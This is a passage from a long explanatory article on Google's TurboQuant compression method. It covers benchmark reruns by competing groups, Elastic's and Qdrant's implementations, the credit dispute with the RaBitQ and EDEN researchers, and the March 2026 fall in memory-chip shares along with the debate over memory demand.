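Gao and colleagues then timed both methods on an A100 GPU, using their own GPU version of RaBitQ. RaBitQ was about 1.2 times as fast as TurboQuant for vectors with 200 coordinates and 1.8 times as fast for those with 1,536 and 3,072. The timings included rotating the vectors but not copying them to the GPU. They also ran a faster version of RaBitQ on an ordinary server with 48 processor cores, and its time and TurboQuant's on the GPU were within a factor of ten of each other.

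GPU versions of RaBitQ may not have existed when Google ran its tests. Fehér and Long, with colleagues at Nvidia and elsewhere, published a complete GPU search system based on RaBitQ in 2026, so the earlier lack of GPU support was a gap in the available software. Readers of the TurboQuant paper might have mistaken it for a limit of the method.

### The accuracy tests repeated

Gao and colleagues also repeated the search tests with the same three types of vectors and numbers of bits. They ran each test ten times and averaged the results because both methods use random rotations. RaBitQ found the true best match more often than TurboQuant on all three sets. Its lead was largest at 2 bits and when only the first few results counted. The lead shrank as $k$ grew, because every method nearly always finds the best match within its first 64 results.

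RaBitQ scored lower in the TurboQuant paper than in these reruns, by more than the usual variation between runs. Gao and colleagues couldn't determine why. They did not compare search speeds because Google had released only a simple Python version of TurboQuant's scoring step, and comparing it with RaBitQ's optimized code would have been unfair.

Google's authors don't appear to have published a response to the reruns. According to Gao, Amir Zandieh promised in March 2026 to correct the description of the test conditions, but only after the ICLR conference.

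The reruns also cast doubt on TurboQuant's one-bit correction, which Google's researchers had justified mainly by the needs of vector search. In every test, the MSE version, which omits the correction, found more of the best matches than the version with it. This is because search only requires ranking documents correctly, and the MSE version shrinks all inner products by nearly the same factor. At 2 bits, true scores of 0.8 and 0.7 become about 0.71 and 0.62 on average, so the better document still ranks first. The correction adds noise that can reverse their order.

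### Elastic's test on ordinary processors

Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, found the same thing when it tested both versions. For queries and documents at an angle of 60 degrees, the correction raised the noise from 0.025 to 0.031 at 2 bits and from 0.007 to 0.011 at 4 bits, after Elastic had removed any constant scale factor.

Elastic mainly wanted to compare TurboQuant with its own compression method, OSQ, and it advertised OSQ as 10 to 40 times faster. Its engineers measured how long an Apple M2 Max took to score one document with 768 coordinates:

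| Bits per coordinate | TurboQuant, full-precision query | OSQ, full-precision query | OSQ, compressed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 nanoseconds | 67 nanoseconds | 7 nanoseconds |
| 2 | 293 nanoseconds | 132 nanoseconds | 14 nanoseconds |
| 4 | 216 nanoseconds | 94 nanoseconds | 22 nanoseconds |

The advertised figure compares the first column of times with the last. When both methods used a full-precision query, OSQ was only two to four times as fast.

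OSQ rounds to an evenly spaced grid, so its codes are whole numbers that a processor can multiply directly. TurboQuant's centroids are unevenly spaced, and Elastic's version had to look each one up in memory. This doesn't explain the fortyfold gap at 1 bit, the largest speedup Elastic measured. A 1-bit codebook has only two values, one the negative of the other, so it is also an evenly spaced grid, and software can score it by comparing and counting bits. The gap at 1 bit therefore reflects how Elastic programmed TurboQuant.

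TurboQuant had a lower squared error than OSQ at every bit-width (0.007 against 0.011 at 4 bits), but it used more memory because Elastic padded its vectors from 768 to 1,024 coordinates, the next power of two, for the Hadamard transform. With the same padding and rotation, OSQ matched TurboQuant at 1 and 2 bits and came close at 3 and 4.

OSQ did much better than TurboQuant on artificial vectors with a large component in common, which Elastic considers typical of real embeddings. Unlike TurboQuant, OSQ subtracts the average vector before rounding. OSQ ranked documents within 20 degrees of the query more accurately with 1 bit per coordinate than TurboQuant did with 4. At 45 degrees and beyond, 4-bit TurboQuant was more accurate. A shared component also seems to explain TurboQuant's poor results on Qwen's keys, so subtracting it first would probably help TurboQuant both in vector search and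 in compressing keys.

### What Qdrant adopted and changed

Qdrant, which makes a database for vector search, added TurboQuant to version 1.18 in May 2026. Ivan Pleshkov, the engineer who did the work, writes in *TurboQuant in Qdrant* that the paper's algorithm needed extensions to work in production.

Qdrant uses only the first stage, without the one-bit correction. It builds its graph by comparing stored vectors with one another, which is simpler with codebook positions alone. It also uses a length correction for decoded vectors, taken from RaBitQ and much like the one in vLLM.

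The most important addition is a form of calibration. Rotated coordinates of real embeddings don't all follow the same bell curve, so Qdrant samples the vectors in each part of the database and estimates a shift $s_j$ and a scale $a_j$ for each coordinate. Instead of $x_j$, it rounds $x'_j = a_j(x_j+s_j)$, which fits the codebook better. The inner product with a query is then

$$\langle q,x\rangle=\sum_j \frac{q_j}{a_j}\,x'_j-\sum_j q_j s_j$$

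The database can compute $q_j/a_j$ and the second sum once per query, so the calibration adds no work per document. The calibration itself takes a few seconds when the database builds its index. Qdrant's version therefore depends slightly on the data, unlike the original TurboQuant, but it still doesn't need to learn codebooks.

Qdrant also solved much of the speed problem that Elastic describes. It rounds the centroids to 8-bit integers and the query to 16-bit integers. The 16 centroids of a 4-bit codebook then fit in a single processor register, where one instruction can look up many codes at once. For 1-bit codes, Qdrant counts bits as RaBitQ does.

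Qdrant tested the result on ten datasets. Recall is the share of the correct results that a search finds, and the averages over all ten were:

| Format | Compression from 32 bits | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 95.4% |
| Older 8-bit format | 4 | 92.9% |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 8 | 93.2% |
| TurboQuant, 2 bits | 16 | 85.6% |
| Older binary format, 2 bits | 16 | 70.5% |
| TurboQuant, 1 bit | 32 | 73.5% |
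| Older binary format, 1 bit, 8-bit query | 32 | 69.4% |
| Older binary format, 1 bit | 32 | 59.6% |

The 4-bit version was about as accurate as the older 8-bit format and took up half the space. It scored 0.7 to 4.6 points lower than uncompressed vectors, depending on the dataset. The two smallest losses were on encyclopedia entries that appear to use the same family of OpenAI embeddings as Google's tests, so those tests may have shown the method at its best.

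Qdrant compared TurboQuant only with its own older formats and didn't test the extensions separately, so readers can't tell from its results how well the paper's version would have done. Qdrant gave no search speeds in its article, but acknowledged in its release notes that TurboQuant is slower than the binary formats.

Search systems often keep the original vectors alongside the compressed ones to recheck the best candidates, which limits the storage they save. DBTA's *Qdrant 1.19 Reduces Vector Storage, Improves Throughput* reports that version 1.19 added an option to store only the 4-bit codes.

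### Google's later search software

Google's engineers have since changed the method for search too. Like TurboQuant, *RSLM* (Lenhardt, Dobos and colleagues, 2026) uses a random rotation and Lloyd-Max centroids at 1 to 4 bits, with no training. But it subtracts a nearby reference point from each vector, compresses only the remainder, and then corrects the length of the complete decoded vector.

*GINGER* (Mirrokni, 2026) describes an open-source search library that Google released in November. The library uses a two-level version of TurboQuant called Nested TurboQuant. It reads a coarse part of each code to move through the graph and the full code to rank the final candidates. At 95% recall, it handled on average 1.8 times as many queries per second as the fastest competitor on each dataset. The library also builds its graph in a newer way, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the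 codes alone. The codes come close to floating-point accuracy with 2.6 times less memory, a much smaller saving than the eightfold compression of a 4-bit code.

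## The dispute over credit with the authors of RaBitQ and EDEN

Two groups of researchers say the TurboQuant paper gives them too little credit. EDEN's developers point out that TurboQuant's first stage is a special case of their 2022 method. RaBitQ's developers say the paper misdescribes their method and compares it unfairly. Both groups are largely right about the published work, but neither has shown that Google's researchers took the idea from them. EDEN came before RaBitQ, which complicates RaBitQ's claim to be first.

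### The order of publication

The oldest of these methods come from research on federated learning, in which many computers train one model together. Each computer repeatedly sends a long vector of changes to a central server, which averages the vectors. Compressing them reduces network traffic. Shay Vargaftik, Ran Ben-Basat and colleagues presented the one-bit method DRIVE for this purpose in 2021, and in 2022 they extended it to any number of bits as EDEN. According to Ben-Basat and colleagues, EDEN became part of OpenFL, Intel's open-source software for federated learning, that same year.

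RaBitQ came out of Jianyang Gao's doctoral research in Singapore, under Cheng Long. Gao and colleagues say they submitted the one-bit version to the database conference SIGMOD in October 2023 and made it public in May 2024. In September 2024, Gao, Gou and colleagues presented a version for more bits in *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space*. They released code with both papers.

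QJL, the source of TurboQuant's one-bit correction, also dates from 2024. Two of its three authors, Amir Zandieh and Majid Daliri, later wrote the TurboQuant paper with Majid Hadian and Vahab Mirrokni. It appeared in April 2025, seven months after the second RaBitQ paper and about three years after EDEN.

### How RaBitQ works

Like TurboQuant, RaBitQ starts by multiplying every vector by the same random rotation matrix. It then rounds each coordinate to an evenly spaced grid centered on zero. With 2 bits, the allowed values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The coordinates of a rotated vector are usually much smaller than that, so before rounding, the program multiplies the vector by a factor $t$. It picks the $t$ for which the rounded vector points closest to the direction of the original.

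Take a rotated vector with only four coordinates, (0.1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.7), which has length one. The choice of $t$ can lead to four different results:

| Factor $t$ | Rounded vector | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.43 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 |
| 1.43 to 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.92 |
| 2 to 10 | (0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.98 |
| above 10 | (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.90 |

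The program picks the third row and stores the four values as their grid positions, the integers 2, 0, 3 and 3. Checking every possible result is slow for long vectors, so Gao and colleagues also let the program try a fixed set of factors or use one average factor for all vectors.

RaBitQ also stores one more number for each vector. If $x$ is the rotated vector and $\hat x$ the rounded one, this number and the estimated inner product with a rotated query $y$ are

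$$f=\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\langle x,\hat x\rangle},\qquad \langle x,y\rangle\approx f\,\langle \hat x,y\rangle$$

The factor $f$ restores the vector's length and removes the bias that rounding causes. In the example, it is 1/2.6, or 0.385. For the query (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the true inner product is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.385 × 2.5 = 0.96. Such errors average to zero over many random rotations.

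Because the codes are whole numbers on an even grid, a program can compute scores from them without decoding anything. With $x_u$ for the vector of stored integers and $b$ for the number of bits,

$$\langle\hat x,y\rangle=\langle x_u,y\rangle-\frac{2^b-1}{2}\sum_j y_j$$

The sum at the end depends only on the query, so the program computes it once and reuses it for every stored vector. A search program can also read just the first bit of each code to get a rough score, then read the other bits only for promising documents.

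### What the methods have in common

| | DRIVE and EDEN | RaBitQ | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Federated learning | Vector search | KV caches and vector search |
| First step | Random rotation | Random rotation | Random rotation |
| Allowed values | Lloyd-Max centroids | Even grid, fitted to each vector | Lloyd-Max centroids |
| How it removes bias | One factor per vector | One factor per vector | One sign bit per coordinate, plus the residual's length |
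| Main guarantee | Average squared error | Probability of a large error | Average squared error, compared with a floor for all methods |

TurboQuant is closer to EDEN than to RaBitQ. Its MSE version is EDEN without the final scale factor. Ben-Basat and colleagues also found that much of TurboQuant's analysis was already in their earlier papers. The supplement to the DRIVE paper derives the Beta distribution of a rotated coordinate, and the EDEN paper uses the Lloyd-Max algorithm to choose the centroids. Both teams suggest using the faster Hadamard transform in practice.

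RaBitQ also overlaps with EDEN. Its factor $f$ has the same formula as EDEN's unbiased scale factor. With one bit, each method stores only the sign of each rotated coordinate, so unbiased DRIVE and one-bit RaBitQ would decode a vector to the same result if they used the same rotation. RaBitQ's developers added the search for the best $t$, the fast integer arithmetic and the guarantee about large errors.

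Gao nevertheless describes RaBitQ as the first work in its problem setting to combine random rotation with vector quantization and prove optimal guarantees. The guarantee seems to be new, but the combination isn't. Ben-Basat and colleagues say in a footnote that DRIVE and EDEN came before RaBitQ and that they have told RaBitQ's developers this. Gao and colleagues cite both methods in their own footnote, saying they had only recently learned of them.

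TurboQuant's main theoretical additions are therefore the use of QJL on the leftover error and the lower bound that applies to every method. TurboQuant also tests the approach on language models, and Ben-Basat and colleagues accept that showing its use in several settings is a contribution. But vLLM and Qdrant both dropped the QJL correction, so what engineers adopted from TurboQuant was mostly already in EDEN.

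### Gao's three complaints

Gao made the dispute public in March 2026, shortly after Google's blog post. The first complaint is that the TurboQuant paper describes RaBitQ as a grid-based form of product quantization and doesn't mention that it rotates the vectors. A reader would therefore not learn that both methods begin with a rotation. Even a short description can mention this step. *RaanA* (2025), a paper on compressing trained models, covers the rotation, the integer codes and the rescaling factor in one sentence.

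An ICLR reviewer independently raised the same issue. Gao quotes the reviewer as writing that RaBitQ and its variants resemble TurboQuant because they all use random projection, and says the reviewer asked for a fuller comparison. Gao says Google's authors instead moved their description of RaBitQ from the main text to the appendix in the final conference version.

The second complaint is about RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees. The TurboQuant paper called them suboptimal, "likely due to loose analysis", without giving an argument, although the second RaBitQ paper already contained the proof of optimality discussed earlier.

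Finally, Gao objects to the speed test, in which RaBitQ ran on one processor core and TurboQuant on an A100 GPU. Zandieh and colleagues wrote of "the advantages granted to the baseline methods" in their vector search tests. They were discussing accuracy, but readers could easily have thought the whole comparison favored RaBitQ.

### The correspondence

Most of what is known about the private exchanges comes from Gao, who has published short quotations but not the complete emails:

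| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Daliri asks RaBitQ's developers for help debugging a Python translation of their code. | Gao's account. Daliri has confirmed that the two sides were in contact before the TurboQuant paper appeared. |
| April 2025 | The TurboQuant paper appears. | Public record |
| May 2025 | RaBitQ's developers question the speed test and explain their proof. Daliri says the other authors know about the discussion, but stops replying when asked for corrections. | Gao's account, with a quotation from Daliri about the single core |
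| September 2025 | Google's authors submit the paper to ICLR without the corrections. | Gao's account |
| November 2025 | RaBitQ's developers discover the submission and write to ICLR's program chairs, who don't answer. | Gao's account |
| January 2026 | ICLR accepts the paper. | Public record |
| March 2026 | After Google promotes the paper, RaBitQ's developers write to all four authors. Zandieh agrees to deal with the second and third complaints after the conference, but not the first. | Gao's account, with one quoted sentence from the reply |

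The January exchange matters because Daliri could hardly have translated RaBitQ's code without noticing the rotation, so ignorance doesn't explain why the paper left it out. The authors may have considered the step too ordinary to mention, which is roughly what they later said. Gao calls the omission systematic, but the published quotations don't establish anyone's motives. Nor do they show what Zandieh, Hadian or Mirrokni knew in May 2025, since Gao has only Daliri's word that the others had been told.

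The refusal to discuss the rotation is the weakest part of Google's response. The authors wrote that random rotation had become standard and that "it is not feasible for us to cite every method that employs them". But they had already cited RaBitQ, one of the two methods they compared with TurboQuant in vector search. RaBitQ's developers were asking them to describe it correctly, which would have taken a sentence or two.

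### Daliri's reply

Daliri answered in public on OpenReview, with four points that Machine Heart summarizes.

Daliri first argues that TurboQuant doesn't build on RaBitQ, because random rotation is older than both. Daliri cites three papers on compressing language models or training them with low-precision numbers. Two date from mid-2023, before RaBitQ's developers submitted their first paper. The third, on the QuaRot method, came out in spring 2024, shortly before they made RaBitQ public. In 2017, Ananda Theertha Suresh and colleagues at Google were already rotating vectors before rounding them. Daliri is right that RaBitQ's developers didn't invent the step, and Google's authors could easily have gotten it elsewhere.

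However, Daliri says TurboQuant's real novelty is the exact distribution of the rotated coordinates and the optimal rounding that follows from it. This is the best defense against RaBitQ's developers, since neither idea is in RaBitQ, but it strengthens the case of EDEN's developers because Ben-Basat and colleagues had already presented both ideas in the DRIVE and EDEN papers. None of the four points, as Machine Heart reports them, mentions DRIVE or EDEN.

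Daliri conceded the main issue about RaBitQ's guarantee and promised the correction mentioned earlier. According to Gao, RaBitQ's developers had explained their proof to Daliri point by point ten months before the blog post.

Daliri's third point is that speed isn't central to TurboQuant, which would be just as valuable without the comparison. This is a reasonable view of the compression method, since its error doesn't depend on how fast RaBitQ runs. But the authors published a table in which TurboQuant was about 850,000 to 1.9 million times faster, and they presented fast indexing as one of TurboQuant's benefits. Daliri's point also doesn't explain why they didn't tell readers about the single core.

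Daliri says the critics raised their concerns only after TurboQuant had become widely known. Their public statements did begin in March 2026, but Gao dates the email about the single core to May 2025, when few people had heard of TurboQuant. If ICLR's program chairs received the message of November 2025, they could confirm that RaBitQ's developers complained before the paper was accepted.

### What happened next

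RaBitQ's developers posted a comment on OpenReview and sent a formal complaint with supporting documents to ICLR's general, program and ethics chairs. Neither ICLR nor Google appears to have announced a decision on the complaint.

In April, both groups of critics published technical notes. Gao and colleagues still objected to the paper on all three grounds. Ben-Basat and colleagues took a milder tone. They said they hoped their note would encourage more people to use EDEN, and they didn't accuse Google's authors of copying or ask for a retraction.

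Researchers outside the two groups have mostly sided with the critics, though not always over credit. Machine Heart reports that a reviewer who had given the paper a high score was later very dissatisfied with it. The reviewer had noticed the similarity to RaBitQ during review and objected that the final version didn't discuss how the designs differed. Dettmers reported a failure to replicate the paper, which is a separate problem from who invented the method.

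vLLM's documentation gives the credit to yet another group. It describes vLLM's version of TurboQuant as a simple case of HIGGS, a method from November 2024 that also combines a rotation with an optimized set of allowed values. It names the AQUA-KV paper of January 2025 as the first to apply this approach to the KV cache. If that is right, Google's authors weren't the first to use the approach on the cache either, although they made it famous.

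## The fall in memory-chip shares and the comparison with DeepSeek

Shares of memory-chip makers fell sharply in the two days after Google's blog post of 24 March 2026. Many news reports named TurboQuant as the cause, and it probably contributed. But the war with Iran was also pulling down the whole stock market that week, and shares of Micron, the largest American memory-chip maker, were already falling before the post. Commentators compared the episode with January 2025, when a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek led to a much larger fall in Nvidia's shares.

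### What happened to prices

The post appeared on a Tuesday. On Wednesday, Micron fell 3.4% and SanDisk, which makes flash storage, fell 3.5%, according to Financial News' *Only one-sixth the memory?* (2026). On Thursday the selling spread to Asia, and prices in New York fell further. Jo (2026), in *Google’s TurboQuant jolts memory stocks, but demand outlook seen intact*, gives the closing figures for Korea, and Financial News' *Will TurboQuant Burst the Semiconductor Bubble?* (2026) has most of the American ones. The figure for the Japanese company Kioxia comes from Quartz:

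| Company | Main products | Change on Thursday, 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Working memory and flash | −4.71% |
| SK Hynix | Working memory and flash | −6.23% |
| Kioxia | Flash | almost −6% |
| Micron | Working memory and flash | −6.97% |
| SanDisk | Flash | −11.02% |
| Western Digital | Hard drives | −7.70% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −4.16% |
| AMD | Processors and AI chips | −7.49% |
| Intel | Processors | −6.53% |

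Seagate, which also makes hard drives, was down 8.3% at one point that day, according to Oninvest's *Shares of memory makers in the U.S. and Asia fell*.

Bradshaw and Steer reported in the *Financial Times* that American memory companies had lost almost $100 billion in market value that week, which is the most widely quoted total. Micron, whose shares had fallen 15% since the previous Friday, accounted for more than $70 billion of this. But its shares fell only about 10% over Wednesday and Thursday, so roughly a third of its loss for the week came on Monday and Tuesday, before the first full day of trading after the post.

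Micron's decline had begun the week before. The company published excellent results on 18 March, with revenue almost triple that of a year earlier, but its shares then fell for four days in a row. By 24 March they had lost about 15% (Torre News, *Micron stock sinks for a fourth straight day despite dominant earnings report*, 2026). AllMind, summarising the same story, attributes the fall to profit-taking, higher planned spending on factories and doubts that such high profit margins could last.

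Prices kept falling for a few days after the first shock. Financial News' *Memory stocks such as Micron surge* (2026) puts the total fall in Micron's shares from 19 to 30 March at 30.3%, and its other figures imply a drop from about $462 to $322. About half of that fall came before the market had a full day to react to Google's post. The next table gives share prices for the three largest memory makers into the summer, some of them calculated from reported percentages.

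| | Micron | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close on 24 March (Micron) or 25 March (Korea) | about $390 | 189,000 won | 995,000 won |
| Close on 26 March | about $350 | 180,100 won | 933,000 won |
| Last close before the rebound | about $322 | about 168,000 won | about 806,000 won |
| 1 April | $368 | 189,600 won | 893,000 won |
| 25 June | $1,214 | 358,500 won | 2,818,000 won |

Samsung's shares returned to their earlier price within a week. SK Hynix's took two weeks, reaching 1,050,000 won on 8 April, according to Kumar's *SK Hynix surges 15% as Samsung's blowout profit lifts chip sector* (2026). They set a record of 1,128,000 won on 14 April, according to Bae's *As the war winds down, an earnings rally is coming* (2026). By late June, Micron and SK Hynix were worth about three times as much as before the fall. When memory shares fell again in October, Hindustan Times' *Why are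 Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026) attributed the drop to a new chip design from the Chinese company CXMT, not to compression.

### The case for selling

Memory makers were earning record profits because AI companies wanted more chips than the factories could produce. According to journalists, investors who sold shares reasoned that if AI needed only a sixth as much memory, the shortage would end early and prices would fall.

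Investors could have reason to sell even if they didn't expect demand to drop to a sixth. In a shortage, buyers bid against one another for the last available chips, so even a modest drop in demand can lower prices considerably. Samsung and SK Hynix shares had also gained more than 50% since the start of the year, according to Catenaa's *Memory Chip Losses Deepen As Google Publicized Breakthrough* (2026), and Micron's value had more than quadrupled in a year. Travis Prentice, an investment manager quoted by Bradshaw and Steer, said that after such gains it was rational for "any marginal news" to push the shares down. Some investors may have used the post as an occasion to take profits, without a firm view about compression.

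TurboQuant itself, though, was a weak reason to sell. The big cloud companies buy much of the world's memory, and their engineers could have read the paper in April 2025 and ordered fewer chips. Instead the shortage got worse, and in March 2026 Micron's chief executive said key customers were getting only half to two thirds of the memory they needed. Catenaa mentioned that the research "had originally come out last year", and on 24 March it only became known to more investors.

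Investors were also reading exaggerated descriptions of TurboQuant. Bradshaw and Steer wrote that it promised to "radically compress AI models" so that they could run on computers with much less memory, and Catenaa said that it reduced the cost of training. In a language model, TurboQuant compresses only the KV cache, not the weights, and it does nothing for training. Jo reported speeds up to eight times faster than Nvidia's H100, but Google had run its speed test on that chip.

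The falls in storage companies' shares are even harder to explain by the technology. While a model is writing, its cache sits in high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory mounted next to the AI chip and made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SanDisk makes flash, which is too slow for this, and Seagate makes hard drives, which are slower still. Some servers do move idle caches to flash drives, so a smaller cache could reduce flash sales a little. But SanDisk fell more than Micron on both days, when it should have fallen less if investors had been working out which products TurboQuant affects. More likely, investors had bought all these companies as one bet on the shortage and sold them together.

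### What else moved markets that week

Stocks fell broadly on Thursday. Iran had rejected an American ceasefire offer, and oil prices rose by more than 4%. The S&P 500 fell 1.7%, its worst day since the war began, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/26/2026* (2026), and the Nasdaq fell 2.4%. The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, March 26* (2026) also attributes the Nasdaq's drop to sharp falls in Meta and Google shares after a court found both companies negligent in a case about social media addiction.

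OpenAI had also just shut down its video model Sora. The company had agreed in late 2025 to buy 900,000 wafers of memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. AllMind's *Samsung, SK Hynix surge 10% as tech rebounds from bruising March losses* lists the shutdown alongside Google's algorithm as a reason investors were questioning demand for memory.

Since all this happened at once, the fall in prices after the post can't show that the post caused it. The shares of similar companies give a rough estimate of what would have happened without the post. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 4.79% on Thursday, so Micron did about 2.2 percentage points worse than the index and SanDisk 6.2 points worse. If Micron's shares normally moved one and a half times as much as the index, they would have fallen 7.2% that day anyway, and the estimated effect of TurboQuant would be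 zero. But the index could also understate the effect, because it includes Micron and because fear of TurboQuant may have hurt other chip companies too. Measured against the Nasdaq, Micron did 4.6 points worse. The estimate for Micron therefore ranges from zero to more than 4 points, depending on the comparison.

AMD fell 7.49%, more than Micron, even though it sells processors and AI chips and cheaper memory would, if anything, help its customers.

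Wednesday's trading is better evidence for an effect. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Samsung and SK hynix Shares Rattle on Google's "TurboQuant"* that memory shares fell that day while AMD and Intel rose strongly. That pattern suggests a worry specific to memory rather than a general sell-off of chip shares. Still, Micron had been losing about 4% a day since its results, so a further fall of 3.4% wasn't unusual.

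The Korean figures have the same problem. On Thursday the Kospi, Korea's main share index, fell 3.22%, which accounts for much of the fall in Samsung and SK Hynix, though the two companies are large enough to pull the index down themselves. On Friday the Kospi fell more than 4% during the day but recovered almost completely. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Will Google's TurboQuant compress chip demand or accelerate AI prevalence?* (2026), said that concerns over TurboQuant had eased and that small investors were looking for bargains. Over the next two trading days the Kospi lost 7% and Samsung about 6%, while SK Hynix fell much further, by roughly another 13%.

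The rebound, like the fall, has several possible causes. On 1 April, investors hoped that the war was nearly over, and analysts were saying that the fears about TurboQuant had gone too far. On 8 April, the United States and Iran had just agreed to a two-week ceasefire, and Samsung had forecast that its quarterly profit would rise more than eightfold. The rebound therefore doesn't show that investors had changed their minds about compression. But three weeks after the post, investors paid a record price for SK Hynix shares, which they would hardly have done if they had seriously expected Google's method to end the shortage.

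### Where the DeepSeek comparison came from

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, called TurboQuant Google's "DeepSeek moment" in a post on X, and news outlets in several countries repeated the phrase. Prince meant it as praise. According to Jo, the phrase referred to DeepSeek having shown that a company could build a very good model for much less money.

Korean stock analysts also compared TurboQuant with DeepSeek, but they did so to calm investors. Kim Dong-won, head of research at KB Securities, pointed out that Nvidia's shares had plunged after DeepSeek's release and recovered within a month. Kim was comparing two market panics, while Prince was comparing two technical achievements, so either comparison could be right without the other.

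DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and said it had cost a fraction as much to build as ChatGPT. Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's expensive chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $593 billion of its market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history. The losses were recovered within a month, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

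| | DeepSeek-R1 | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|
| What came out | A complete model that anyone could download and use | A blog post about an eleven-month-old paper |
| What was supposed to be cheaper | Building and running a leading model | Storing the KV cache and computing attention scores |
| What outsiders could check at once | The quality of its answers, but not the cost of building it | Very little without writing their own code |
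| Size of the fall | Nvidia: 17%, or $593 billion, in a day | American memory companies: almost $100 billion in a week |
| Time to recover | Under a month | One week for Samsung, two for SK Hynix |

Prince's comparison is weak on technical grounds. R1 was a finished product, and within days people could see that it was nearly as good as the best American models. Google still hadn't released official software for TurboQuant by April, according to AlgeriaTech (2026). R1 also already had a small cache, because DeepSeek's models use the latent attention described earlier. It was therefore proof, fourteen months before Google's post, that a good model can work with much less cache memory.

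DeepSeek also called much more into question. Its claims about cost, if correct, affected the chips needed to train and run a whole model, while Google's claims concerned one part of the memory needed to run a model. The market reactions were consistent with this difference. The memory companies' loss was about a sixth of Nvidia's, even though it covers a whole week and several companies and includes what Micron lost before the post.

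The analysts' comparison did better as a forecast, since memory shares recovered even faster than Nvidia had. It was still a weak argument when they made it, because one panic that passed quickly is little guide to the next. An analyst at the broker Kiwoom warned in Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Are Finished?* (2026) that TurboQuant might not follow the same course. The ceasefire and Samsung's profits, neither related to compression, may have helped the recovery as much as any second thoughts about Google's algorithm.

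## Whether compression reduces demand for memory chips

The investors who sold memory shares in March assumed that a smaller cache would mean fewer chips. Many analysts replied that cheaper AI would attract more use, so demand for memory would rise. The price of DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers, has since almost tripled, so TurboQuant didn't end the shortage quickly, as some investors had feared it would. But the price rise doesn't show that compression increases demand, because few operators used TurboQuant and demand was growing for other reasons.

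### The two arguments

Operators will buy less memory if they buy it according to the work they expect to do, compression reduces the memory each token needs, and the amount of work doesn't grow much as a result.

Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in Korea, came close to this position. According to index.vn, Kwon said that TurboQuant could make language models four to eight times cheaper to run, which could threaten demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of DRAM. That range is far too optimistic, because in the earlier calculation for long documents, sixfold compression cut the chip time per answer by only about a third.

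The opposing argument is known as the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Applied to TurboQuant, the argument is that compression makes AI noticeably cheaper, because memory is a large part of its cost. The lower cost would then lead to longer contexts, more agents and more users, which would need more memory than compression saved.

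The premise about cost has some support. Nikhil Cherian of Google Cloud said in September that memory makes up more than 75% of an AI server's hardware cost (Hart, 2026, *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs*).

The argument depends mainly on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose compression cuts chip time per answer by a third, and the operator lowers its price by a third too. HBM comes attached to the chip, so the operator also needs a third less of it per answer. Users would have to request 1.5 times as many answers to keep demand for HBM unchanged. In general, a 1% price cut has to increase use by more than 1% for HBM demand to grow.

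Kim Dong-won of KB Securities offered an analogy for this response rather than an estimate. Korea JoongAng Daily quoted Kim as saying that people in the early 1990s expected the internet to reduce paper use, but consumption rose for 12 years. The analogy doesn't quite match Jevons's argument, which was about using coal more efficiently, because email was supposed to replace paper.

### Who expected demand to hold up

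Most of the people quoted in the press expected demand to stay strong or grow, and many had an interest in that outcome. SK Hynix, for example, sells memory chips. On its April earnings call, Song Chang-seok, its head of flash-memory marketing, said methods like TurboQuant "are not about using less memory". According to The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*, he said they let customers offer more AI services with the same memory.

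In AMD's test, a server using TurboQuant could do about twice the work of one using a BF16 cache with the same memory, or the same work with about a quarter of the memory. Song assumed that operators would choose to do more work, while the investors who sold assumed they would choose to use less memory.

Brokers also have an interest, since they earn money when clients trade and rarely tell them to sell. In a note on 30 March, the Korean broker Eugene Investment & Securities called the fall in memory shares excessive. According to the note's disclosures, 98% of the firm's ratings were "buy" and none were "reduce". Kim Rok-ho of Hana Securities, quoted by Jo, questioned how quickly Google's results would carry over to real systems and thought DRAM prices might rise more than expected.

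Eugene's best argument was that operators had already compressed their caches by a factor of two to four, so they couldn't shrink them another sixfold. Eugene also argued that little further compression is possible because TurboQuant is already so close to the theoretical limit. This argument is weaker because that limit doesn't apply to methods that use patterns in real caches, such as Nvidia's KVTC.

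Two professors at the Korean university KAIST also expected little effect on HBM. Yoo Hoi-jun told Jo that a smaller cache doesn't necessarily mean operators use less HBM. Kim Joungho, known as the "father of HBM", agreed that the effect would be limited but said flash memory could be affected, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Father of HBM' Kim Joungho*. This is plausible, since Nvidia's system for keeping idle caches on flash drives holds about 9,600 terabytes per rack, according to 卜's Chinese article on AI and memory demand, *AI推理如何创造新的内存需求*.

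Jinwon Lee, technology chief of the AI-chip developer HyperAccel, told The Asia Business Daily there was "absolutely no chance" that memory demand would fall, because agents generate so much cache. TrendForce, which sells research on the memory market, predicted in *TurboQuant Reshapes AI Inference* (2026) that TurboQuant would increase demand, citing the Jevons paradox. Ray Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis said only that TurboQuant wouldn't necessarily lead to fewer chips, according to Bulios' *TurboQuant panic hits memory stocks, but the AI fuel story is still*.

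### How large the saving could be

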